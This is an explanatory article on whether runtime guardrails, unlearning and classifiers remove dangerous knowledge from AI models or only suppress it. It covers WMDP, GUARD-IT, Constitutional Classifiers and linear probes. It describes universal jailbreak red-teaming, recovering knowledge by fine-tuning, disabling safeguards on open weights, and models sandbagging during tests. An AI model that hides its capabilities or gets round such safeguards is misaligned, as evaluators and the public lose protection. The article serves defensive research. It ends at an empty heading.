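# Can runtime guardrails remove dangerous capabilities from an AI model?

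## What a model stores and where safeguards act

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text and other data, some of which covers viruses, toxic chemicals and ways of breaking into computers. Knowledge that helps a vaccine researcher or a network administrator could also help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid, so developers add safeguards. Some safeguards screen users' requests and the model's answers. Others train the model to refuse harmful requests. A smaller group aims to keep the knowledge out of the model or remove it afterwards. Whether a safeguard removes a dangerous capability or only blocks access to it depends largely on which part of the system it changes.

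A model can have a dangerous capability and safeguards against its use at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level no earlier OpenAI model had reached. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them, even in well-defended systems and without human direction. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 with this capability in place and strengthened the safeguards around it.

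### How knowledge gets into the weights

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple, connected processing units usually called neurons. The strength of each connection is a number, and these numbers are the model's weights. Language models are trained mostly to predict the next piece of a text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote, when the model gets an example wrong during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model does a little better.

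Pretraining, the first and largest stage, repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces what developers call a base model. The model learns facts about pathogens the same way it learns facts about cities, from the training examples, and it has no separate store of dangerous facts for an engineer to delete.

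The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. The activations, the intermediate values that the network computes as it turns a prompt into an answer, differ from one prompt to the next. Some safeguards read activations, which does not change the weights.

A base model has broad capabilities but no built-in safety behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from an industry body of leading AI developers, describes how post-training adds it. Developers collect examples of good answers, including refusals, and train the model to imitate them. This is a form of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Developers also have people, or other AI systems working from written principles, judge the model's answers, and then train it towards the answers that score well. Both methods change the model's weights,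 as does fine-tuning by customers, for instance to read medical images.

Post-training does not necessarily change the knowledge stored in a model's weights. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models of about 7 and 8 billion weights with their post-trained versions. They gave a model a true statement, such as one placing a city in the right country, and recorded its activations. They then gave it a false statement that differed only in the subject and swapped in the recorded activations one position at a time. A position contributed to the stored fact if the swap pushed the model's answer from "false" towards "true". For the Llama 3.1 models, the resulting maps of the base and post-trained versions correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. But the pattern of activations associated with refusing harmful requests differed between the versions.

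The experiment used small models and simple facts (cities, number comparisons, Spanish words), so it cannot show what happens to expert knowledge of virology in a much larger model. Post-training also added some new internal representations of the facts, but the old ones still worked. The result agrees with the assessment of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, which writes that current safety training changes surface behaviour without changing underlying capabilities.

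### One dangerous request, step by step

People rarely use a model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines models with a chat interface, web access, content processing and other software. Suppose a user asks such a system for help making a nerve agent. Details vary between companies, but a well-defended system handles the request roughly as follows.

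| Step | What happens | Does it change the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | A classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) reads the prompt and can block it | No |
| Model | The model computes an answer or a refusal from its weights; a small detector may read the activations | No |
| Output check | A classifier reads the answer, sometimes while the model is still producing it, and can stop it | No |
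| Account monitoring | The provider looks for patterns across a user's conversations and can end sessions, call in a human reviewer or, in severe cases, alert the police | No |

When the model refuses a request, it does so because earlier post-training shaped its weights, so in that sense the refusal comes from the model itself. But refusing does not change the weights, which still hold any hazardous knowledge they held before the request.

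Developers rely on this separation when they test. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests of Astra (attempts to get past the model's refusals) on the model alone, with the production classifiers switched off, and describes the results as a measure of only one layer of protection. It also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. The same weights can therefore answer a request from one user and refuse it from another, so a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. Restricting who may use a capability also presupposes that the model has it. In *Path to Astra*, published shortly before the release, OpenAI planned to offer advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers first and to widen access for defenders later.

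### Guardrails and runtime governors

In the narrow sense, a guardrail is a safeguard that checks or blocks prompts, answers or actions while a model is in use, without changing its weights. This definition covers the input check, the output check and account monitoring, but not trained refusals, because training put them into the weights.

A runtime governor is a guardrail outside the model that decides which of its outputs or actions may take effect. It matters most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes one such design and defines an agent's technical capability as the set of actions the agent could produce, given its model, tools, credentials and environment. It treats authority as separate from capability, so the model may propose an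 action, but an outside "governance system" decides whether the action goes ahead. The system enforces its decisions at the point where an action would have consequences, so the design does not depend on the model staying within its assigned role. Even a governor that blocks every dangerous action does not shrink the set of actions the model could propose.

Writers use "guardrails" in different senses. The Frontier Model Forum uses "safety guardrails" for something that malicious fine-tuning can compromise, so the term must include behaviour trained into the weights. Other writers call guardrails in the narrow sense external safeguards, filters or scaffolding. A company's statement that its model "has guardrails" may refer to a classifier, refusal training or both, and the difference matters a great deal to whether the guardrails can remove a capability.

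### Sorting safeguards by where they act

Safeguards can act on the training data, the weights or the running system. The Frontier Model Forum instead sorts them into five classes by purpose, and the two schemes correspond fairly well.

| Frontier Model Forum class | Examples | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limitation | Filtering training data; unlearning (training a model to lose chosen knowledge) | Training data or weights |
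| Behavioural alignment | Training on refusals; training on human or AI feedback | Weights |
| Detection and intervention | Classifiers, detectors that read activations, human review | Running system |
| Access control | Identity checks, tiered access, limits on an agent's permissions | Running system |
| Supporting ecosystem | Sharing threat information, better screening of DNA orders | Outside the AI system |

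Only capability limitation is meant to leave the model without the knowledge. Behavioural alignment also changes the weights, but it is meant to change how the model uses the knowledge it has. A method that changes the weights may still only suppress a capability, so that the model stops showing it while the weights still support it. Where a safeguard acts is therefore evidence of whether it removes a capability, but not proof.

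In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum reported that developers relied more on measures applied after deployment than on newer methods of limiting capability, because they could implement and assess the post-deployment measures more reliably. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that biological foundation models, which learn from genetic and protein sequences, cannot recognize a user's intent or refuse a request. The safety of these models therefore depends mostly on external controls.

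### Closed and open weights

All of the runtime steps can work only if someone is able to run them. When a company keeps its weights private, every prompt passes through servers it controls, so it can check each prompt and answer, suspend accounts, and roll out a repaired safeguard to all users at once. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes these options as a rich toolkit that the deployer has because it fully controls the points of access.

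Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. A person who runs one on their own computer sends prompts straight to the weights, with no input check, output check or account monitoring unless they choose to install them. Both the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describe external safeguards on such models as something users can trivially disable. The Institute still sees some use in shipping them, because they prevent accidental harm, stop unsophisticated misusers and give developers ready-made parts for their own products. They offer very little protection against a determined person, who can also fine-tune the model, so even safeguards inside the weights have to withstand further training.

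Release is also irreversible, because hosting sites can take a model down but cannot recall copies people have already made. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that versions of a model become hard to trace once they spread, which limits monitoring after release. Developers must therefore make some of the most important safety decisions before release.

Models range from fully closed to fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models published with their data and code. In between, some companies let customers fine-tune a model on the company's own servers, where the company can screen the training data. Theft could also make a closed model more like an open one, because the thief would hold the weights without the guardrails, although by December 2025 nobody had publicly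 confirmed such a theft. Advanced open-weight models tend to lag behind the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. A dangerous capability that a company's guardrails restrict today may well be available for download before long, with no enforceable guardrails.

### Measuring hazardous knowledge

To test whether a safeguard removes knowledge, researchers need a way to measure it. The usual public measure is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which cost more than $200,000 to build. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it with 4,157 multiple-choice questions: 2,225 on cybersecurity, 1,520 on biology and 412 on chemistry. Later evaluations use a somewhat smaller set, with 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry questions. The benchmark does not cover nuclear or radiological weapons.

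WMDP is a proxy because a public exam on actual weapon-making would be dangerous. Its questions instead cover precursors and components of the hazardous knowledge, along with closely related topics, and experts removed anything they judged sensitive. To check whether the proxy works, Li and colleagues kept 122 of the removed biology questions private and tested two models on them before and after unlearning. Both models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones. This result is encouraging, but the check covered only two models and one subject.

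Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. In the standard procedure, the tester computes which of the four answer labels the model assigns the highest probability, so the model doesn't write an answer. Capable models score far above chance. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b got 86.3% of the biology questions and 73.3% of the chemistry questions right, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick got 86.4% and 76.5%. Refusals had little effect on these scores, since gpt-oss-120b declined 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions, and the other models declined none.

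A score somewhat above the 25% expected from guessing does not necessarily show that a model knows any virology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, so a model could beat chance by a wide margin through test-taking habits alone. The researchers therefore made a stricter set of 868 questions, leaving out every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a version with 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options side by side. Contamination is also a problem for benchmarks in general, since a model may have seen the test questions during training.

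Even a genuinely high score does not show that a model can build a weapon. Li and colleagues note that a model may know the separate facts but lack the reasoning to combine them into the right sequence of steps. O'Brien and colleagues add that real biological risk may depend on skills the test leaves out, such as interpreting images and using tools. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) similarly cautions, in discussing its chemistry results, that differences on a forced-choice test do not directly establish differences in operational misuse.

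Some evidence supports that caution. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) cites earlier studies in which GPT-4 answered 60–75% of WMDP correctly, while a range of models gave people no significant advantage over using the internet alone. That finding is now old and can't be assumed to hold for current models. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. WMDP's multiple-choice format can also understate the danger, since a real attacker would want help with open-ended problems.

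Low scores are more informative, because a model that fails these questions probably lacks knowledge that a weapon-maker would need. But the test measures only outputs, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model may hold more knowledge than its outputs reveal. A fall to 25% after an intervention could therefore mean either that the knowledge is gone from the weights or that it is still there but no longer reaches the answer.

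## The difference between suppressing a capability and removing it

The two possible explanations for a low WMDP score after an intervention correspond to what Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call removal and suppression. Their paper argues that developers should treat hard limits on what a model can do as a goal separate from alignment (training a model to follow human intentions and values).

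Removal permanently erases a capability from a model's weights, so that nobody can elicit it by prompting, tools, further training or any other means. Suppression stops the capability from showing while the weights still support it.

Siddiqui and colleagues classify system-level safeguards, such as filters on prompts and answers, as suppression because these "offer only conditional mediation by design". A filter sits between the user and the model, and it works only if it is running, the request passes through it, and it recognises the request. If any condition fails, the user gets whatever the model would have answered without the filter. Training a model on sample refusals or human preferences also mostly suppresses capabilities. Filtering the training data and unlearning are generally meant to remove them, although unlearned knowledge has sometimes come back.

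A suppressed capability is still latent in the model, and researchers disagree about where latent ends and absent begins. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as a behaviour that testers can score. They average the score over many questions and many ways of prompting, and the capability is present if

E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ

where m is the score of model M on question q with prompt p, E is the average and τ is a baseline. The average must stay significantly above the baseline, and small changes of wording must not upset it. The paper calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the activations while the model runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model would need training to acquire it. Siddiqui and colleagues draw the line further out, and count a capability as latent if fine-tuning can bring it back. For dangerous knowledge the wider definition seems the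 safer one, since people can and do fine-tune models.

### Removed against whom, and at what cost

Under the wider definition, no capability can be removed absolutely, because someone with enough data and computing power can teach a model virology whether or not it had that knowledge before. "Removed" therefore means removed relative to a stated kind of access and a stated amount of data and computing power.

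*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of unlearning methods, also argues that a guarantee is only as strong as the class of attacker it has been tested against. It distinguishes three depths of forgetting. Under behavioural suppression, the model no longer produces the unwanted answers to ordinary prompts. Representation-level attenuation weakens the knowledge in the model's internal activations, though part of it may still be recoverable. True forgetting leaves a model equivalent to one trained from scratch without the data.

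| Attacker | What the attacker has | What protects against this attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompts and answers only | Behavioural suppression, if the attempts are casual |
| Grey-box | Also some facts about the model, such as its family or that its developer applied unlearning | Attenuation raises the cost but does not stop the attacker |
| White-box | The weights and activations themselves | Only true forgetting |

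Most published evaluations assume a black-box attacker. When a developer reports, based on a standard benchmark, that a model has "successfully unlearned" something, Shankar and colleagues would read this as a claim about suppression under restricted conditions. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access from the start.

The table doesn't account for the attacker's resources. A person with the weights, a few dozen documents and one afternoon is a much weaker attacker than a laboratory with a large corpus and a month of computing time. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that making elicitation harder is worthwhile even if an attacker with unlimited resources would still succeed, because most realistic attackers have limited resources.

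*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues that the term "machine unlearning" is overused and should be reserved for a precisely defined operation. Unlearning is exact if the treated model follows the same probability distribution as a model trained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give different weights. Unlearning is approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays below a chosen tolerance.

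The retrained model never saw the data, so it serves as the baseline. If a little harmless fine-tuning brings the knowledge back in the treated model but does not produce it in the retrained one, Yoon and colleagues conclude that the data still had a latent influence on the treated model. On this view, removal can at most make recovering a capability as hard as teaching it to a model that never had it.

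### The argument, premise by premise

The case that guardrails cannot remove a dangerous capability is short:

1. The capability rests on the model's weights.
2. A guardrail does not change the weights.
3. So the capability survives the guardrail.

The first premise is sound for knowledge that a model can produce unaided, because a model stores what it learned in training only in its weights. It is less secure for capabilities that also depend on outside material. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a model retrained without one person's records. A user supplies that person's address and demographic details, and the model combines them with what it learned from similar people to reveal something about the person's health. The result depends on both the weights and the prompt. Similarly, an agent that breaks into networks needs a network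 connection as well as knowledge. Cutting the connection removes a real capability from the agent, but the model keeps the knowledge, and the agent regains the capability if the connection returns.

The second premise is true by definition if "guardrails" is used in the narrow sense. Siddiqui and colleagues extend it to methods that steer a model's activations, which they think can only suppress capabilities because they do not alter the weights. Bogen and colleagues remark that output filters arguably have nothing to do with unlearning, though researchers now commonly classify them as unlearning. The premise fails if "guardrails" includes refusal training, which does change the weights. In that case, experiments are needed to determine whether refusal training removes any capability, because the argument cannot settle it.

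Changing a model's weights does not guarantee that a capability is removed either. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) demonstrates this in a small network that compresses a list of features into a shorter hidden code and then reconstructs the list. In one experiment, the researchers trained only the reconstructing half to stop outputting a feature. The weights changed and the feature's output shrank, but the half that produces the hidden code did not change. A small further change restored the feature's output in some cases but not in others. This simple network gives little evidence about the size of the effect in a language model, but it shows that training can change the weights without removing the information.

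The conclusion follows from the premises if "capability" means something the model has, but not if it means something users can get out of a deployed product. Many people who care about safety would say the product is what matters.

### Whether it is enough not to answer

If a chatbot never gives out instructions for making a nerve agent, the knowledge in its weights seems harmless. On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether guardrails remove capabilities.

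Yoon and colleagues concede much of this objection in a section titled "Isn't It Enough to Not Answer?" They agree that the main risk in many deployments is that users will extract private data or unsafe instructions. Where the goal is only to control outputs, they call non-disclosure "a valuable and often sufficient objective". *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning for language models, similarly states that data protection law may require real removal, whereas filtering harmful knowledge may require only suppressing the output.

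The limits of removal also support the objection. Bogen and colleagues point out that deleting data does not guarantee safe outputs, because models generalise. A model retrained without a certain phone number may still generate it from patterns it learned from other phone numbers, and an image model retrained without copyrighted pictures of Spiderman may still draw something very like him. A developer who cares about outputs would therefore want to check them even after a successful removal.

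Yoon and colleagues reply that not answering is insufficient in two situations. The first is when the safeguard has to withstand later changes to the model. A test with a fixed family of prompts measures control over the output only under those prompts, and the same information may reappear under other prompts or after further training. The second is when the influence of the training data itself has to be removed. Suppose a company trains a model on another company's worked solutions to mathematical problems without permission, and later has to make the model "unlearn" them. A model that refuses every question from that collection would pass a simple test. But if it still solves other hard problems better than it would have without the collection, it has kept an ability it gained from the data, which Yoon and colleagues call a derived capability. Similarly, a model could refuse questions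 about a particular pathogen and still apply the laboratory reasoning it learned from papers about that pathogen.

This reply limits the objection but doesn't defeat it. The objection still seems right for a closed model whose guardrails hold, where suppression gives the public the protection it needs. Those two conditions explain why Shankar and colleagues disagree with *SoK* about hazardous knowledge. They list it among the threats that only true forgetting can address, because the people who want it range from casual users to attackers who hold the weights. Once a company publishes a model's weights, each person who downloads them decides what "the deployed system" is.

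### Gated activation redirection

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard called GUARD-IT that is hard to classify as either suppression or removal. It runs while the model is in use and leaves the weights unchanged, but unlike a filter, it acts on the model's internal activations.

To prepare GUARD-IT, the developer collects documents on the subject to forget and sorts them into groups by topic. The developer then runs each group through the model and records the average activations at one chosen layer. The developer also records an average for documents on subjects the model should keep.

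When a user asks a question, a small separate language model compares it with each group. If the question resembles none of them closely enough, the main model runs unmodified. If it resembles one or more, GUARD-IT averages the recorded activations of those groups, takes out the part they share with the material to keep, and scales what is left to a standard length. The result is a direction, v, that stands for the unwanted subject. GUARD-IT then turns the model's current activation, h, away from it:

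h′ = (h − αv) × ‖h‖ / ‖h − αv‖

The number α sets how hard to push, and the double bars denote length. The fraction at the end restores the activation to its original length, because a change in length would disturb later layers.

Turani and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model. Its score on the cybersecurity part of WMDP fell from 43.10% to 26.47%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing on a test of this size. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. RMU, the unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP, changes the model's weights. It brought the same model to 28.20% on the cybersecurity questions and 57.50% on MMLU. On these scores alone, Turani and colleagues' method did at least as well as RMU without changing the weights.

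However, Turani and colleagues say that the forgotten content "stays in the parameters" and that anyone with access to the weights can recover the original model. They still argue that GUARD-IT does more than a guardrail, based on a control experiment on TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors. TOFU is useful here because researchers can train a comparison model that never read about some of the authors.

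The control used the same mechanism to pick out questions about those authors and then instructed the model to refuse. This withheld the answer but barely changed the probability the model assigned to it internally. A statistical test distinguished the refusing model from the comparison model (p = 0.003; TOFU counts anything above 0.05 as indistinguishable). GUARD-IT changed the activations and, with them, the probability the model assigned to the right answer, and the test found no difference from the comparison model (p = 0.77).

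This is a real difference from a filter, but there are several reasons not to call it removal. On a set of questions five times larger, which gives the test more power to detect differences, GUARD-IT failed too (p = 0.0014). An attacker who knew about the defence could still separate forgotten examples from ones the model had never seen, with a score of about 0.75 where chance is 0.5. The gate fired on 86% of the questions it should have caught, on 74% when the researchers added jailbreaks, and on 1% of unrelated questions. Every question it missed went to the unmodified model. All of these figures come from tests on fictitious authors, and Turani and colleagues had no comparison model for cybersecurity.

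They also count it as an advantage that an operator can inspect, adjust or reverse each request to forget. Reversal is possible only because the knowledge is still in the model, so the original behaviour can return whenever the gate misjudges a prompt. For this reason, Yoon and colleagues class methods of this type as control over the deployed system.

GUARD-IT therefore suppresses a capability unusually deeply but does not remove it. A customer who uses the model through a company's servers, and whose question triggers the gate, may notice little difference from a model that never learned the subject, but someone who has the weights still has the original model. Turani and colleagues intend the method for closed models and say that it does not replace removing the capability from the weights when a developer releases them. Their result also shows that a model can fall almost to chance on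 WMDP with its weights unchanged, so a low score alone is not evidence of removal.

### Proving that a capability is absent

One success proves that a model has a capability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks one. The model may have refused, the testers may have prompted it badly, or a safeguard may have blocked an answer the model could have given. The model may also be sandbagging, which means hiding what it can do during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), testers examined five models, some of them trained to underperform. They classified only one correctly at first, and two once they could train the models themselves.

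Developers sometimes want to argue that a model is safe because it is incapable. According to *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), such an "inability argument" must show that the model could not perform the dangerous action even if it were sufficiently motivated and nothing else stood in its way. The evidence can be direct, from tests of the action itself, or indirect, from tests showing that the model lacks a skill the action requires. Either way, evaluators must be confident that they have seen the model's best performance. Because a guardrail stands in the model's way, its success does not support an inability argument, and evaluators have to test the model without it.

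Looking inside a model helps to some extent in telling suppression from removal. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) applied 12 well-known unlearning methods to image classifiers, then tried to restore the forgotten categories from the models' intermediate layers. Most of the methods had high restoration rates, so they had only suppressed the information, which a test of outputs would not have revealed. Image classifiers are much simpler than language models, so the rates may not carry over. A failed restoration would also have shown only that this way of restoring the information did not work.

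Siddiqui and colleagues describe certifying that a capability is absent, rather than merely failing to appear, as a critical open challenge. Shankar and colleagues write that the field cannot currently certify removal for any deployed unlearning method. Judging by the recommendations of Yoon and colleagues, a certificate would name a reference model, ideally one retrained without the data, and report how closely the treated model matches it. If retraining isn't feasible, the developer could use a substitute, such as a version of the model saved before it was trained on that data, and state what the substitute fails to capture. The certificate would also include tasks that draw on the same capability without repeating the forgotten material, and attempts to recover the knowledge from both the treated model and the reference model. Shankar and colleagues would add that the people making these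 attempts should know which unlearning procedure the developer used and have access to the weights.

Even a perfect match with the reference model would not show that a dangerous capability is gone. It would show that certain documents had left no influence, but a retrained model can still answer a question if the same information appears elsewhere in its training data, as Yoon and colleagues acknowledge. Bogen and colleagues make the related point that a developer can delete a particular paper on designing viruses, but "how to synthesize a toxic molecule" is a pattern that a model may piece together from many harmless sources, so no list of documents corresponds to it. The same difficulty applies to WMDP, which tests knowledge of a field rather than of a defined set of texts. A certificate of absence would therefore also have to show that the reference model lacks the capability, under a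 stated kind of access and budget.

Another obstacle is that retraining one of the largest models without part of its data is often prohibitively expensive. Shankar and colleagues think the closest thing to a genuine audit for now is a determined attempt to recover the knowledge from an unlearned model, and they describe the findings of such attempts as consistently negative.

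## Classifiers that screen prompts and answers

The main test of a guardrail is also a determined attempt to recover knowledge, although the attacker usually has only prompts to work with. The guardrail with the most detailed published record is Constitutional Classifiers, which the AI company Anthropic developed to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The classifiers are a simple kind of runtime governor because they control which outputs reach the user.

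Anthropic designed these classifiers mainly against universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is one prompting strategy that defeats a model's safeguards on most dangerous questions in a domain. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain this focus in *Constitutional Classifiers*. People without training can't check a model's claims about chemistry, so they need reliable answers. Making a weapon also takes many steps, and novices would need detailed help with nearly all of them, so a trick that works once, on one question, is of little use to them. But a universal jailbreak would "effectively convert models into variants without any safeguards", which implies that the knowledge is still in the model.

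### The first version

Sharma and colleagues began with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for which content is allowed and which is forbidden. For chemical weapons, allowed content includes explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications, while forbidden content includes ways to acquire or purify restricted chemicals. Specifying what is allowed keeps the classifiers from blocking everything that mentions chemistry. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

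AI models then wrote most of the training examples. A "helpful-only" model, not trained to avoid harm, wrote questions covering every category in the constitution and both harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers added variety by translating and paraphrasing the examples and by generating simulated attacks. They also added harmless conversations from contractors to teach the classifiers what ordinary use looks like. The guardrail therefore depends on a model that will write about the forbidden subjects, at least well enough to provide realistic examples.

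The researchers fine-tuned two language models on this material. The input classifier reads the prompt and can block it. The output classifier reads the answer while Claude is still producing it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token it estimates

p(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₖ)

which is the probability that the complete answer will be harmful (y = 1), given its first k tokens. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system stops the answer. It cannot take back text that the user has already seen, so the classifier has to recognise a harmful answer early.

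To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants had to get answers to ten forbidden CBRN questions. The researchers estimate that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Some extracted harmful information, but nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gives. Nobody got more than six answers with a similar level of detail to the unrestricted model's.

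The prototype refused far more requests than later versions. An improved system, built to block chemical-weapons information, refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts not used in training, while the same model without classifiers refused 14%. The classifiers raised refusals on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a plain-language account of both generations, reports that a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

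### Reading the answer together with the prompt

Further testing exposed a weakness in the 2025 design, which checked prompts and answers separately. An answer that looks innocent by itself can be plainly dangerous when read with the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore built an "exchange classifier" that evaluates both together. It checks the prompt first, then the answer in batches of tokens, using the whole exchange as context. The researchers' existing input classifier worked well in this role, so they didn't need a new training method. But it was larger than the old output classifier, so the new system used about 50% more compute than the separate input and output classifiers.

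To reduce the computing time needed, they split the job between two models in what they call a cascade. A small model screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, which makes the final decision. A false alarm from the small model only uses some extra computing time, so the researchers could set it to flag far more exchanges than they would want to refuse.

The small model costs about a third as much to run as the large one and passes about 10% of exchanges on to it. For every 100 exchanges, the first stage costs as much as about 33 runs of the large model and the second stage as much as 10, so the first stage accounts for about 77% of the total cost. With newer models and other savings, the cascade cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier alone.

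### The linear probe

Since most of the remaining cost came from the first stage, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the small model with a linear probe. This is a very simple classifier that reads the activations Claude computes anyway as it writes. At each token, the probe calculates

p(y = 1 | x₁, …, xₜ) = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- y = 1 means that the exchange contains harmful content, and x₁, …, xₜ are its tokens up to position t. The left side is therefore the probability of harm, given the exchange so far.
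- ψₜ is the list of activations at position t. The version that worked best joins the activations from all of the model's layers into one long list.
- W is a list of the same length, with one learned number for each activation. Wᵀψₜ means multiplying each activation by its number and adding up the results.
- b is a learned constant that moves the total up or down.
- σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns the total z into a probability. A total of 0 gives 50%, and a total of 3 gives about 95%.

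W and b belong to the probe and are not part of Claude's own weights.

A probe trained in the simplest way raises too many false alarms, because a single odd token can push z up even when the text is harmless. The researchers therefore averaged z over 16 consecutive tokens during training. In use, a running average that favours recent tokens also smooths z and needs less memory.

The labels caused another difficulty. Each label covers a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. Suppose two exchanges open with the same words and only one turns dangerous. If every position counted equally, training would push the probe towards 50% throughout the shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted the error at each position by

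wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged total at position t, the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange, and τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest totals. With τ = 1, the value they used, a position with an average of 3 counts about 148 times as much as one with an average of −2. Positions where the total is low have little effect on training, so the probe can treat the harmless opening as harmless. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange has a large effect, which makes sense because in use a single flag can end the answer.

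The probe takes almost no compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

The researchers tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not used in training. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, a lower rate than with the small first-stage model and nearly as low as with the large one. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining it with the large classifier worked better than using either alone, partly because the two made different mistakes. The researchers chose how to weight the two on the same data they used to report the result, which may slightly overstate it, but equal weighting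 did almost as well. The attacks were fixed in advance, so nobody could adapt them to the probe.

The final system, which Anthropic tried on Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses the probe as its first stage. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and for those exchanges the system combined the two totals:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

OpenAI uses a related design for GPT-6 Astra. In higher-risk uses, classifiers monitor the model's activations for signs that it may be about to produce harmful content. When they detect such signs, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. A fast classifier also screens all conversations for biological, chemical or cybersecurity topics, and a reasoning model assesses whatever that classifier flags. OpenAI has to train and tune the activation classifiers separately for each model because activation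 patterns differ between models.

### What the red-teamers found

Cunningham and colleagues tested each system by asking red-teamers to develop a universal jailbreak for eight CBRN questions. For each question, a language model listed the points that a detailed harmful answer would contain, and further model calls counted how many of them an answer covered. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as the answer from a model without safeguards. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

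| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Attacks that succeeded on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0 |

Red-teamers reported taking an average of 27 hours to find each of the four attacks that fully defeated the old design. The only attack that fully defeated the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find.

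The rates suggest steady improvement, but some are based on very small counts. At the old system's rate, red-teamers would have found about four vulnerabilities each in the exchange classifier and the final system. They found two and one, respectively, and luck could explain those differences. They found five in the cascade, compared with about 11 expected at the old rate, which is firmer evidence of improvement. However, the researchers changed the questions and the payments before testing the cascade, and the classifiers guarded different Claude models. Cunningham and colleagues think the choice of model matters little, because earlier work found that robustness depends mostly on the classifiers.

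According to a footnote to the cascade's results, expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. The zero in the table therefore depends on who took part and how long they tried, as well as on the quality of the classifiers. The final system's zero comes from about a third as many queries and needs the same caution.

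### The cost to ordinary users

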